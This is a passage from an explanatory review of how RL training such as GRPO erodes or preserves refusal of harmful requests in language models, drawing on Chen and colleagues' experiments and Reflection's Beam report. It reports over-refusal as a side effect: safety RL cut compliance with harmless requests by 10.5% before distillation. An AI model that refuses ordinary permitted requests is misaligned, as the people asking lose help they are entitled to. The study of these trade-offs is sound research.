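The problem occurs in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and R1-distilled models using ordinary GRPO with a safety reward, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO reduced harmful answers on HarmBench only from 35.1% to 27.7%. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses persisted and became more varied in meaning during training.

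They attribute the growing variety to the entropy bonus. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the bonus and the KL penalty remain, so the model spreads its probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. But their theorem assumes that every response within reach is unsafe. If a refusal still has a probability of 0.001, flattening with $a = 0.8$ would raise it to about 0.004 in the two-response model, but more than 96% of eight-response groups would still contain no refusal. None of the four training methods they track over time isolates the effect of the bonus, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it contributed.

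Their solution, which doesn't depend on entropy, is to also train the model to imitate a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt. This gives the model a refusal to learn from even if it never produces one itself. Adding this step raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%. The full method, which also includes the KL penalty on harmless prompts, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on HarmBench to 4.0%, while its average score on maths and science rose from 76.1% to 80.6%.

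### Adding safety prompts to the RL mixture

A more direct way to protect refusal during RL is to include harmful requests in the training mixture and use a judge that rewards refusing them, so that selection favours refusal. Song and colleagues restored abstention in a similar way.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for this approach in an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company started with one pretrained model and made two specialised versions. It trained one with RL on reasoning and coding tasks, and trained the other on a separate mixture for safety and general behaviour. It then trained the final model to learn from both (distillation).

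Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the second model's RL mixture, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. A judge rewarded the model for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Reflection also dropped tasks the model handled reliably before RL, to concentrate training on the rest.

| Stage | Relative change in refusal of harmful requests | Relative change in compliance with harmless requests |
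|---|---|---|
| RL with safety tasks | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation into the final model | −4.4% | +9.9% |

If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. A small share of safety tasks was therefore enough to strengthen refusal during RL, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Distillation then reversed about half of the safety gain and most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

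The Beam figures don't show how much refusal the reasoning and coding RL would have removed on its own, because that training took place in the other specialised model, whose refusal rate Reflection doesn't report. The fall in refusal during distillation might come from that model's influence or from distillation itself.
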